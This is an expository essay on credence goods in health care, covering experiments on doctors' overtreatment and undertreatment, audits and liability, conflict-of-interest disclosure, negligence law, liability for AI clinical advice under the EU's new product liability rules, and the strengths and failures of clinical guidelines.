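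With no rules, a seller who cares only about money gives every buyer the minor treatment and bills her for the major one. A cure is worth 10 to a buyer, but half the buyers stay ill, so the treatment is worth 5 on average. A buyer who foresees this will pay no more than 3, because she gets 1.6 if she stays away and prices are whole numbers. At that price the seller earns 1, which is less than he gets for doing nothing, so nobody trades, even though honest treatment would cure every buyer at an average cost of 4.

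A seller who is liable for inadequate treatment has to cure every buyer. He gives the major treatment only to those who need it, because giving it to the others would cost him an extra 4 and bring in no extra revenue. Every buyer therefore gets the right treatment, but he bills them all for the major one, so half the bills are false. Buyers expect this and will pay up to 8, which leaves him an average profit of 4 per buyer.

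If the seller is not liable but the buyer can see which treatment she received, he can bill only for that one. His choice of treatment therefore depends on how much he earns from each.

| Prices of the minor and major treatment | Profit on the minor | Profit on the major | What a self-interested seller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 8 | 4 | 2 | Gives everyone the minor treatment |
| 3 and 9 | 1 | 3 | Gives everyone the major treatment |
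| 4 and 8 | 2 | 2 | Has no financial reason to give the wrong one |

At prices of 4 and 8, the major treatment brings in 4 more and costs 4 more, so the seller makes the same profit on either treatment. The buyer needs to know only that the profits are equal and doesn't have to judge the diagnosis. In theory, sellers should choose equal-profit prices voluntarily, because buyers who understand the incentives will pay more for treatment they can trust. This safeguard would be attractive because it needs no inspector or court. But equal profits only remove a reason to cheat and don't give the seller a reason to take care.

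### What sellers did in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues tested these predictions on 936 students, who played buyers and sellers for real money over 16 rounds. The experiment independently varied whether sellers were liable for inadequate treatment, whether buyers could verify which treatment they had received, whether buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and whether buyers could choose between several sellers. This produced 16 versions of the market. The table shows the four in which buyers could neither choose between sellers nor recognise them.

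| Rules | Buyers who traded | Major problems that sellers undertreated | Share of the possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Buyer can verify the treatment | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Seller is liable | 82% | Impossible | 84% |
| Both | 82% | Impossible | 81% |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicted, but verification barely helped. The market without rules did better than predicted because some sellers were honest. More than a quarter of the sellers gave the right treatment in every round, although nothing stopped them from cheating.

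Verification failed partly because sellers rarely chose equal-profit prices. They most often charged 6 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one. These prices look fair because buyer and seller gain equally from honest treatment, 4 each if it is minor and 2 each if it is major, but they give the seller twice as much profit on the minor treatment. Even sellers who charged the equal-profit prices of 4 and 8 overtreated in 38% of cases. At those prices, the minor treatment leaves the buyer with 6 and the seller with 2, while the major treatment leaves each with 2. A seller who resents gaining less than the buyer can therefore overtreat to make their gains equal without losing any profit, and Dulleck and colleagues think many did so.

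The result suggests a risk in paying advisers equally for every recommendation, even though real doctors may not resent their patients' good fortune. When pay favours neither option, an adviser's other motives, such as finishing early or avoiding an awkward conversation, determine the recommendation.

Letting buyers recognise sellers, with no other rules, made buyers more trusting and raised trade from 45% to 63%, but it did not reduce undertreatment. Competition lowered prices and brought more buyers in, but without liability the sellers still undertreated most major problems. Buyers knew only their own history with each seller, so a public record might have worked better.

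The experiment may understate the benefit of verification, because buyers had to accept whatever the seller chose once they had agreed to trade. *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability* (Li, Ouyang and Zhang, 2022) presents a theoretical model in which buyers can refuse after hearing the recommendation. With liability alone, they sometimes turn down an expensive repair to keep the seller from overcharging, so some major problems go unsolved. If they can also verify the repair, they accept more often, and this gain outweighs the loss from the overtreatment that remains. Patients can also refuse treatment, so an itemised bill may help more in medicine than it did in the laboratory.

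### Unneeded treatment in real practices

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland, and 28% of them recommended treatment anyway (*Health Services as Credence Goods*, 2020). Dentists with shorter waiting times were more likely to do so, which suggests that some were trying to fill empty appointments. The number of dentists nearby made no significant difference, so competition did not protect the patient. In ordinary visits, dentists recommended unneeded treatment less often when the patient appeared to have higher social status.

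Some of the 50 dentists may have recommended treatment by honest mistake or because they believed in treating early. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) classifies every such recommendation as fraudulent, which seems too strong. The patient loses the same money either way, but a fine might deter a dishonest dentist, while a mistaken one needs better training.

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also review evidence that doctors' earnings affect their treatment decisions. American doctors who were not radiologists ordered many more MRI scans after they bought their own scanners and could bill for the scans. In Japan, where doctors often sell the drugs they prescribe, the profit on each drug influenced what they prescribed. Similarly, when researchers posed as life insurance customers in India, agents tended to favour products with higher commissions, and as few as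 5% of their recommendations were suitable.

Patients who can check a doctor's advice seem to get different advice. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. Doctors may be healthier or more wary of surgery, so overtreatment may not explain the whole gap. Still, one would expect such a gap if some surgeons recommend fewer operations to people who could recognize a weak case for surgery.

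### Checks and penalties

Liability worked so well in the experiment partly because the software did not let liable sellers undertreat. A real court has to find out what a doctor did and whether it was adequate. Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and Waibel (2020), in *Monitoring institutions in health care markets*, therefore let players acting as doctors cheat and varied the chance that somebody would check.

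The minor and major treatments again cost the doctor 2 and 6, but their prices were fixed at 3 and 8. A doctor who treated a major problem honestly earned 8 − 6 = 2. One who gave the minor treatment and billed for the major earned 8 − 2 = 6. If a check exposed him, he had to pay the patient 10 for the lost cure and 1 for the check. If the probability of a check was *q*, undertreatment earned him 6 − 11*q* on average, which is more than 2 when *q* is below 4/11, or about 36%.

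Without checks, doctors undertreated 40% of the patients with major problems. Randomly checking 65% of cases reduced this to 12%, and checking 35% reduced it to 16%, even though cheating was still slightly profitable at that rate. Checking 10% had no effect, with undertreatment at 41%. This is discouraging because the German health insurers' inspection service reviewed roughly 5–15% of hospital cases at the time.

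A larger penalty could make up for rare checks. Cheating gained the doctor 4, so with a 10% chance of a check he would have had to lose more than 40, instead of 11, for honesty to earn him more on average. Angerer and colleagues cite another experiment in which a 10% chance of an audit did reduce lying. Players reported babies' birth weights and earned more for lower ones, and anyone caught by an audit lost nearly all their earnings. The share of false reports fell from almost three-quarters to about half, but players lied more about things auditors could not check.

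Hiding the rate of checks from doctors reduced undertreatment only at first. When Angerer and colleagues did not reveal that the rate was 10%, undertreatment was 22% over the first eight rounds, compared with 38% without checks. Over the last eight rounds it was 39%, about the same as without checks.

Letting patients request a check reduced undertreatment to 9%, whether they decided before or after learning how their treatment had turned out. This looks promising for credence goods, but the inspector was cheap and always knew the right treatment. When Angerer and colleagues made the inspector miss a fifth of the cheating, undertreatment was still only 11%, but even this inspector never accused an honest doctor. A patient who suspects that her cardiologist chose a blood thinner for the wrong reasons has no such inspector and can only ask other cardiologists.

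### Duties of loyalty

A duty of loyalty, which lawyers call a fiduciary duty, requires an adviser to put the other person's interests before his own. Company directors, trustees and some professionals owe this duty. *Codifying Physicians' Fiduciary Duty to Rebuild Patient-Physician Trust in China* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) argues that it closes a gap in medical negligence law. In China, a patient who sues a doctor usually has to prove that the doctor fell below a medical standard and caused her physical harm. A doctor who prescribes an expensive drug when a cheap one works equally well may harm only her finances, so a negligence claim would usually fail.

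Zhao and Wang would let such a patient recover her losses and make the doctor hand over his improper gain, even if she suffered no injury. To protect honest judgment, they borrow a rule from company law. A court would presume that the doctor acted in good faith. The burden of proof would shift to him only if the patient showed self-dealing, bad faith or fraud, such as a kickback from a drug company or a hidden share in the clinic he referred her to.

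A layperson can prove a payment much more easily than a mistake in medical reasoning. But Zhao and Wang also want the duty to cover overtreatment for profit, and a patient would need an expert to show that the treatment was unnecessary. Their article is a proposal and offers no evidence that such a law would change how doctors behave. Even if it did, a loyal doctor could still be wrong about clotting.

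Some courts already treat loyalty as part of informed consent. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor had developed a valuable cell line from a leukaemia patient's tissue without telling the patient he planned to. The California Supreme Court held that a doctor must disclose research or financial interests that may affect his medical judgment, which leaves the patient to work out what difference those interests make.

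### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosing a conflict of interest can harm the people it is meant to protect. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's estimate was too high. These advisers suggested higher figures when they had to disclose this incentive than when they could keep it secret. Volunteers who were told of the conflict discounted the advice, but by too little, and ended up worse off than those who were not told.

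To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the jar holds $15. An adviser with an undisclosed interest suggests $20, and the volunteer lowers this to $17. If the adviser has to disclose his interest, he suggests $25, and the volunteer lowers it by twice as much, to $19. She is more sceptical, but her estimate is now $4 too high instead of $2. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, or they may feel that misleading someone is acceptable once they have warned them.

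Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted advice less after an adviser declared a conflict, but felt more pressure to follow it because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased if the information came from somebody else, or if people could decide in private or change their minds later. A public register of payments and a few days to think are therefore better than disclosure by the adviser in person.

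These experiments used games among strangers, with advisers who could not avoid their conflict of interest. Doctors can often refuse a company's money, and may do so if they know that patients will hear about it. Disclosure may therefore protect patients by discouraging doctors from taking on conflicts of interest, even if it does little to improve patients' judgment. The same reasoning would apply to members of guideline panels.

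### How courts judge negligence

British courts still use the Bolam test, from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), to decide whether a doctor treated a patient negligently. Mr Bolam received electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle-relaxing drug or firm restraint, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Doctors disagreed about whether these precautions were wise. The judge told the jury that a doctor was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supported what he did, and the jury found for the hospital.

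A judge in a medical case is a layperson with an expert witness on each side, which is Goldman's novice/2-expert problem. Under the Bolam test, the judge mostly doesn't have to decide which expert is right about, say, muscle relaxants, only whether responsible doctors really hold the view the defence puts forward. That is much easier to establish, but it means a whole profession can be wrong without any of its members being negligent.

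*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) slightly widened judges' scope to question expert opinion. A two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to attend. She said that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, so the court had to decide whether that choice would have been negligent. Expert witnesses disagreed. The House of Lords held that a court may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, and should ask whether the experts weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. It added that judges would seldom have reason to reject expert opinion, and it ruled against the family.

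Under *Bolitho*, judges do check some of an expert's reasoning. A judge can notice when an expert has ignored an obvious risk or contradicted himself. Unlike a patient, the judge also has weeks to prepare, access to the records, and lawyers who question both experts. But the judge still can't tell whether an expert's estimate of the risk is right, so an expert who cites a plausible but wrong figure for the risk of bleeding will normally pass the test.

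*Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and colleagues, 1991) compared medical records with legal claims in New York and found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. In the laboratory, checks at a much higher rate than this failed to deter anyone, although a lawsuit harms a doctor far more, in lost time and reputation, than the laboratory penalty harmed the players.

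### Defensive medicine

Fear of a lawsuit can also lead doctors to order tests and treatments that protect the doctor more than the patient, a practice called defensive medicine. Dulleck and colleagues point out that liability encourages overtreatment when the diagnosis is uncertain, as it usually is outside the laboratory.

The earlier example shows why. Suppose the prices are 4 and 8, and the doctor is 90% sure that the problem is minor. The major treatment would cost an extra 4 to avoid a 10% chance of losing a cure worth 10, an expected benefit of only 1, so the minor treatment is clearly better. But if the doctor must pay 10 in damages whenever a treatment fails, he expects to earn 2 − 1 = 1 from the minor treatment and 2 from the major one. Liability therefore restores the motive to overtreat that the equal-profit prices had removed.

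The result depends on who pays for the extra treatment. If the doctor charged the same price for both treatments and paid for them himself, he would not spend 4 to save 1. In most health systems an insurer or the state pays, so the extra treatment costs the doctor little. A negligence rule should also create less waste than automatic damages, because a responsible colleague would support the minor treatment. This reassures a doctor only if he trusts the courts to agree.

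Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used a feature of American law to measure how the threat of lawsuits affects treatment. Members of the armed forces could not sue over treatment in military hospitals, but their relatives treated in the same hospitals could sue the government. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less hospital care, and Frakes and Gruber found no sign that their health suffered. The threat of lawsuits therefore apparently led to more treatment but made patients little safer. However, the same doctors treated both groups, and careful habits they learned because some patients could sue may also have protected those who could not.

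This is hard to reconcile with the laboratory results, where liability produced most of the benefit, probably because the two kinds of liability have little in common. Liability in the experiment guaranteed everyone adequate treatment, while in a hospital it gives a few patients a chance of compensation years later, after a dispute between experts. Dulleck and colleagues note that pain and recovery are hard to prove in court. A doctor's being liable is therefore much weaker evidence that the doctor is honest than the experiment might suggest.

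### Liability when the adviser is an AI system

An AI system has no income to protect and pays no damages, so liability can only influence the doctor who uses it, the hospital that buys it and the company that develops it. They are also the ones with conflicts of interest. A developer that earns a commission on every scan its system recommends has the same conflict as a doctor who owns a scanner. A hospital can insist on a flat fee, so that the developer earns the same profit whatever the system recommends, but the developer may have other customers, such as drug companies or insurers, who prefer one recommendation to another.

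Doctors have the least power to improve the system, and current law may push them towards ignoring it. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) concluded in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that an American doctor who follows or rejects an AI system's advice generally risks liability only if he departs from standard care and the patient is harmed. Assuming the blood thinner is standard care for the woman with the irregular heartbeat, her doctor risks liability if he withholds it on the system's advice and she has a stroke. If he prescribes it against the system's advice and she bleeds, standard practice protects him. His safest course is therefore to follow the system only when it recommends what he would have done anyway, so its advice can't improve his decisions.

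Jurors may see it differently. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer described such cases to 2,000 American adults. Participants judged doctors more favorably if they accepted the system's advice to give standard care than if they rejected it. But when the system advised something unusual, doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting the advice and giving standard care. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) found that people judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality more harshly if an AI system had spotted it. Telling participants how often the system raised false alarms reduced this effect.

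Both studies used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear experts and discuss the verdict, so the findings may not carry over to court. If they do, a doctor who disagrees with the system has a new reason to practise defensive medicine, and may order a scan he considers pointless because the system flagged something. It would be fairer to judge him only on what he could check, such as whether the system had the right kidney test, and to hold the developer responsible for the rest.

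### The European Union's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, without requiring proof that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract or pay the victim less because someone else, such as a doctor, also made a mistake.

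Two of its provisions deal directly with a claimant who cannot check the product:

- **Disclosure of evidence.** A claimant who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
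- **Presumptions for complex products.** Sometimes a claimant still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. If she shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume it. The same applies to the causal link between the defect and the harm. The manufacturer can then try to prove the opposite.

Suppose the woman's doctor follows the AI system's advice to withhold the blood thinner, and she has a stroke. She can't show how the system reached its recommendation. But the developer's test results might show that its advice was best for only 60% of patients who had recently fallen. If so, and if nobody warned hospitals, that would be good evidence of a defect. If trials show that the drug prevents six in ten such strokes, it would probably have prevented hers. The developer would then have to explain why the system was sound or why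 the stroke would have happened anyway.

These rules pass the same test as the doctor's extra burden of proof, since they make up for something the claimant lacks. One bad outcome still doesn't make a defect likely, because a good system is sometimes wrong, and she will probably need an expert to interpret the test results. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, so if a biased system steers a patient towards a needlessly expensive treatment, she gets nothing under the directive unless the treatment harms her.

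The directive applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Older systems stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new rules, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Member states had until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and by June only Hungary had done so. Germany published its act on 27 October. German courts can also order disclosure from third parties such as suppliers and supervisory authorities, who may withhold trade secrets, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The Irish government had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

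National law still governs claims against doctors and hospitals for careless use of AI. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in the ordinary liability rules but withdrew it in 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). Britain is further behind; its Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 about treating software and AI systems as products and expects to report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

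No court has yet had time to apply the new European rules to a medical AI system, so their effect on developers can only be inferred from the incentives they create. The rules give developers one reason not to test their systems, because a developer has to disclose only the evidence it has. One that never measured how its system performs on patients who fall has no unfavourable results to disclose. The directive partly counters this incentive. A developer can escape liability for an undiscovered defect only by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed it, and its own failure to look is no excuse. Breaking a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question also creates a presumption that the product is defective. If regulators required developers to test their systems on patients who fall and keep the results, a claimant could rely on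 that presumption whenever a developer had not done so.

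## Clinical guidelines as reasoning checked in advance

A competent doctor with no conflict of interest can still recommend a treatment that doesn't work, because he has misread the trials or never read them. A clinical guideline is a published set of recommendations for a condition, drawn up by a panel from a review of the evidence. It is meant to answer Walton's question about backup evidence in advance.

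*Should a Physician Offer Recommendations Based on Experience* (Lown and Victor, 2018) traces the first professional guidelines to 1931, when the American College of Surgeons published advice on cancer services and fractures. Most guidelines are far more recent. *Responsibility in Health Care* (Heimer, 2006) cites a count of 1,700 since 1970, over three-quarters from after 1990.

### How a panel makes a guideline

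The panel starts with a question narrow enough for research to answer, one that specifies the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes. For example, in people over 65 with atrial fibrillation (the medical name for the woman's irregular heartbeat), how many strokes does a blood thinner prevent, and how many serious bleeds does it cause, compared with no drug? "Who needs a blood thinner?" would be too vague. The choice of outcomes matters because the panel won't learn whether the drug causes tiredness unless it asks.

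Reviewers then search for every relevant study. They write down their method beforehand, which makes it harder to pick only the trials they like. If the studies are similar enough, they combine the results.

Many panels grade the evidence with a system called GRADE, although not every medical body applies it strictly (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*). GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. Certainty is how confident the panel is in the estimated effects, on a scale from very low to high. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have design flaws, contradict each other, cover patients unlike those the guideline is for or give imprecise estimates,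 or if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished. They can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large.

Strength is how firmly the panel recommends the treatment. It depends on certainty, but also on the balance of benefit and harm, how much patients' preferences vary, and often cost. A strong recommendation means that nearly all well-informed patients would want the treatment, and a conditional one means that many would not.

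Suppose excellent trials show that a drug causes two serious bleeds for every stroke it prevents. The panel can be highly certain of this and still make only a conditional recommendation, because the drug is worth taking only for patients who mind a stroke more than twice as much as a bleed. A conditional recommendation is therefore a signal to the doctor to ask how much worse the patient considers a stroke than a bleed.

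Panel members often settle the wording by vote. At a breast cancer conference in Vienna in March 2025, between 61 and 69 members of a 70-specialist panel voted on each of the 81 questions that *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* later put to AI systems. A recommendation can result from a vote of 64 to 1 or 35 to 30, so a panel ought to publish the count.

Finally, the panel publishes its recommendations, ideally with the evidence behind each, and revises them as new trials appear. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI, points out that updates are very infrequent because the process is formal and involves many experts.

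### A question the patient can ask

A guideline lets the woman ask whether her doctor's advice follows it and, if not, why not, instead of having to ask whether the trials justify the drug for someone like her.

The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline on atrial fibrillation shows how much simpler this can be. It gives a patient one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, arterial disease and being aged 65 to 74, and two points each for an earlier stroke and being 75 or over. It recommends a blood thinner for patients with two or more points, and recommends that doctors consider one for patients with a single point. The woman is 70, so she has at least one point, and high blood pressure would give her another. She could nearly work out her score herself. If she has two points and her doctor advises against the drug, she knows that he should explain why, even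 if she may not be able to judge his explanation.

The guideline also gives the doctor less to defend. The panel has already argued that the drug helps people with two points, so he only has to explain why the patient is or isn't one of them. She still has to trust the panel, just as she had to trust the board that licensed him.

Patients may not know which guideline applies. According to *Clean & Clear* (2025), British hospitals write their own local guidelines alongside the national ones, and doctors mainly use the local versions. This makes sense because the best antibiotic for an infection depends on which bacteria are common nearby. But a patient who compares her prescription with the national guideline may mistake a sensible local adaptation for an error.

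Patients and doctors may also misjudge how binding a guideline is. Heimer finds that medical rules come from legislatures, insurers, hospitals and professional bodies and are often inconsistent, and that people frequently think the state backs rules that it doesn't. Manski (2018), in *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty*, adds that guidelines are formally only advice, but that an insurer may refuse to pay for anything else and following one helps a doctor defend himself in court. A doctor may therefore follow a guideline for his own sake even when he thinks it is wrong for the patient.

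### Justifying a departure

Lown and Victor describe an invented doctor, Dr O, whose patient has high cholesterol and asks about statins, which lower it. Dr O refuses to prescribe them to anyone, because he and a couple of his patients had terrible muscle pain on them. Lown and Victor would allow a doctor to depart from the guideline if he had studied the evidence, dealt with his own biases and explained his reasoning, but Dr O has let a few vivid cases outweigh the published figures, which show that most people take statins without trouble.

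A patient can partly see this for himself. Even without medical training, he can tell that "I had bad side effects" is a reason about Dr O and that "your liver tests are abnormal" would be a reason about the patient, though he may not know how much a liver test should count.

Dutch disciplinary tribunals come close to requiring doctors to justify departures from guidelines. *Fitness to Practice Tribunals in the UK and The Netherlands* (2021) analysed 50 of their decisions from the spring of 2019, 20 of which cited the law or a guideline. The tribunals treated following a guideline as initial evidence of reasonable practice, and in some cases this was enough to dismiss the complaint. Departing from one without justification led to a sanction. A doctor who departs from a guideline needs detailed arguments and good records, which the tribunal accepted in one case.

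This arrangement passes the repair test because it puts the burden of proof on the person with the expertise. It also sends the doctor's reasons to people who can assess them, since three of the five members of a regional tribunal are health professionals, normally from the doctor's own specialty. However, in most of the 50 cases the tribunal cited no explicit rule, and its medical members relied on their own experience. The study also found that tribunals would not require more of a doctor than the guideline did, even if better care was possible, so following a guideline can excuse mediocre care.

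The duty is not universal. The English tribunal in the same study, which deals with professions such as paramedics and physiotherapists, preferred its regulator's own standards to guidelines from the professions.

### When a guideline beats a doctor's judgment

Requiring doctors to justify departures from guidelines makes sense only if the guidelines are often better than doctors' own judgment. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has worked out when they should be better.

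He begins with an ideal doctor who knows the true chance of every outcome given what can be observed about a patient, and who wants what is best by that patient's own values. No guideline can improve on this doctor's decisions. One that took account of everything the doctor observes would only reproduce them, and one that left something out would sometimes do worse.

Real guidelines leave out a good deal. One American guideline on breast cancer relies on a risk calculator that includes how many of a woman's close relatives have had the disease but not how many close relatives she has, so two affected sisters out of two count the same as two out of seven. The calculator also omits heavy drinking, which may raise the risk.

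The guideline recommends going beyond routine checks if a woman's risk over the next five years is above 1.7%. Manski thinks the threshold should vary with the patient. Suppose the extra treatment makes the disease milder without changing anyone's chance of getting it. Let *C* be what the treatment costs a woman who would have stayed healthy, in side effects and worry, and let *B* be what it gains a woman who falls ill. She should have it if her risk is greater than

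*C* / (*C* + *B*)

For treatments of this kind, a threshold of 1.7% implies that *B* is about 58 times *C*. That ratio may suit most women, but a woman who dreads the side effects should wait until her risk is higher before starting treatment.

Ordinary doctors, however, don't know the true chances. Manski cites a 1989 review by the psychologists Dawes, Faust and Meehl, which found that statistical formulas predicted outcomes better than clinicians, even when clinicians had additional information. A guideline that ignores relevant facts may therefore do worse than a doctor who considers them, or better if the doctor would have misused them.

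An invented example shows how accurate a doctor has to be. A treatment is worth 10 to 60% of patients and costs the other 40% the equivalent of 6. A guideline that recommends it for everyone yields, on average,

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 6 = 3.6

A doctor instead tries to pick out the patients it will help. He classifies each kind of patient correctly with probability *q* and treats only those he expects to benefit. His patients gain, on average,

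0.6 × 10 × *q* − 0.4 × 6 × (1 − *q*) = 8.4*q* − 2.4

This is greater than 3.6 only if *q* is above about 71%. A doctor who is right 65% of the time is more accurate than a coin flip, but his patients average 3.06 and would do better if he followed the guideline. If he is right 80% of the time, they average 4.32, and even if he is always right, they average only 6.

The same figures can be used to work out when a doctor is justified in departing from the guideline. Withholding the treatment avoids a harm of 6 if it would harm the patient and gives up a benefit of 10 if it would not, so withholding is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 10/16, or 62.5%. A doctor who has noticed something unusual therefore needs more than a suspicion that the guideline doesn't fit.

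Patients' values can lower the accuracy a doctor needs to do better than treating everyone. If patients mind the harm twice as much, so that it counts as a loss of 12, treating everyone yields only 1.2, and the doctor does better if he is right more than about 56% of the time. Manski observes that psychologists have compared formulas with doctors at predicting illness, but not at judging what patients want. A doctor who predicts illness poorly may still learn what patients want by asking them. Much of the research also tested yes-or-no predictions, which are weak evidence of how well doctors estimate probabilities. Manski concludes that the evidence doesn't show either approach to be better in general, and he knows of no evidence on whether women do better when doctors follow the breast cancer guideline.

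### Effects on practice and health

Evaluations of clinical guidelines are fairly encouraging. Grimshaw and Russell (1993), in *Effect of Clinical Guidelines on Medical Practice*, reviewed 59 evaluations, and all but four found significant improvements in how doctors treated patients. Only 11 measured patients' health, and nine of those reported a significant improvement. Lugtenberg, Burgers and Westert (2009), in *Effects of Evidence-Based Clinical Practice Guidelines on Quality of Care*, found similar results for Dutch guidelines. Care improved in 17 of 19 studies, and health improved slightly in six of nine.

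Researchers may be more likely to publish successes, so these counts probably overstate how well guidelines work. Lown and Victor also report that adherence remains low, because doctors don't know a guideline, don't believe it, lack the time to follow it, or face another that contradicts it. Still, there is direct evidence that guidelines sometimes improve patients' health, and there was none for periodic recertification of American doctors.

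### Beta-blockers before surgery

The benefit depends on the evidence being genuine. In 2009 the European Society of Cardiology recommended beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, before surgery for patients with heart disease and for anyone having a high-risk operation. The drugs were meant to protect the heart from the strain of surgery. Much of the supporting evidence came from the DECREASE trials, which Don Poldermans led at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. He also chaired the guideline panel.

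The Erasmus Medical Center dismissed Poldermans in 2011 for breaches of academic integrity, after investigators found serious problems with the data in several studies. He denied deliberate misconduct. Bouri, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2014) then combined the nine remaining trials, with 10,529 patients, in *Meta-analysis of secure randomised controlled trials of β-blockade to prevent perioperative death in non-cardiac surgery*. Starting a beta-blocker before surgery raised the number of deaths within 30 days by 27%. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1% to 60%, and one large trial, POISE, dominated it. POISE had appeared in 2008, but the panel had discounted it because of the dose, and the society did not weaken its advice until 2014.

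A patient who asked in 2010 whether her doctor's advice followed the guideline would have been told, correctly, that it did. A second doctor who relied on the same guideline would have told her the same, and she could not have known that the recommendation was unsound. The panel's chairman was also judging his own trials, a conflict of interest that a register of drug company payments would miss.

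Because the trials were public, Bouri and colleagues could recalculate the result. But the mistake took years to correct, and in the meantime every hospital that followed the guideline repeated it.

Manski (2014), in *The value of variation in clinical practice under uncertainty*, argues that treating similar patients alike can be counterproductive when a treatment's effects are uncertain. If nobody knows whether a new treatment would leave every patient 10 units better off or 6 units worse off, giving it to nobody risks forgoing 10 units per patient, and giving it to everybody risks losing 6. Giving it to a randomly chosen 62.5% of patients limits the average loss or forgone gain to 3.75 units per patient in either case. It also creates a randomised experiment, so doctors can soon find out whether the treatment helps or harms.

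This is a good argument for health planners, but an individual patient may not want a lottery to choose her treatment. Planners also learn from the lottery only if somebody records who received which treatment. When doctors simply differ in how they practice, treatments are not randomly assigned and usually not carefully recorded, so Manski's argument does little to justify a doctor who ignores guidelines out of habit.

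### Patients with several diseases

Guidelines usually deal with one disease at a time, but many older patients have several. Manski points out that trials have commonly excluded people with a second illness, so a panel that applies the results to such patients is guessing that they respond the same way.

Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients With Multiple Comorbid Diseases*, worked out what American guidelines would prescribe for an imaginary 79-year-old woman with five common conditions, including diabetes and high blood pressure. She would have to take 12 drugs on a complicated schedule. Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015), in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, examined 12 British national guidelines. They found 32 potentially serious interactions between the drugs recommended for type 2 diabetes and other conditions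 the patient might have, and 27 of these involved chronic kidney disease. The guidelines rarely highlighted such interactions.

For these patients, it may not help to ask whether the advice follows the guideline. A doctor who leaves out a diabetes drug to protect someone's kidneys departs from one guideline to follow another. *Position* cites a published case in which a physician successfully treated a heart patient by reducing the number of pills. A reviewer who checked each drug separately could see that treatment as a series of omissions.

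Software has not removed the difficulty of reconciling guidelines for patients with more than one disease. *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (2025) describes earlier programs that translated guidelines into formal rules and reconciled them. The programs' reasoning was easy to inspect, but specialists had to write the rules for resolving conflicts by hand, which is hard to do for every combination of diseases.

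### Industry ties and rival panels

Many guideline panel members have financial links to companies whose products they assess. Neuman, Korenstein and colleagues (2011), in *Prevalence of financial conflicts of interest among panel members producing clinical practice guidelines in Canada and United States*, looked at 288 members of panels on diabetes and high cholesterol and found that about half had a conflict of interest. The share was 69% on panels without government sponsorship and 16% on panels with it, which suggests that guideline bodies can find experts without conflicts if they try.

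The ties' effect on recommendations is less clear. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations*, estimated that guidelines with conflicts of interest were 26% more likely to favour the product, but the figures were also compatible with no difference. The sensible precaution is to let experts with ties answer the panel's questions but not vote.

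Panels can disagree without anyone being biased. Lown and Victor describe two American statin guidelines. One recommended the drugs to people aged 40 to 75 with a ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke of at least 7.5%, while the other required a risk of at least 10% and at least one further risk factor. A patient with a risk of 8% would qualify under only the first. She can treat the disagreement as a sign that the choice is close and decide by her own preferences.

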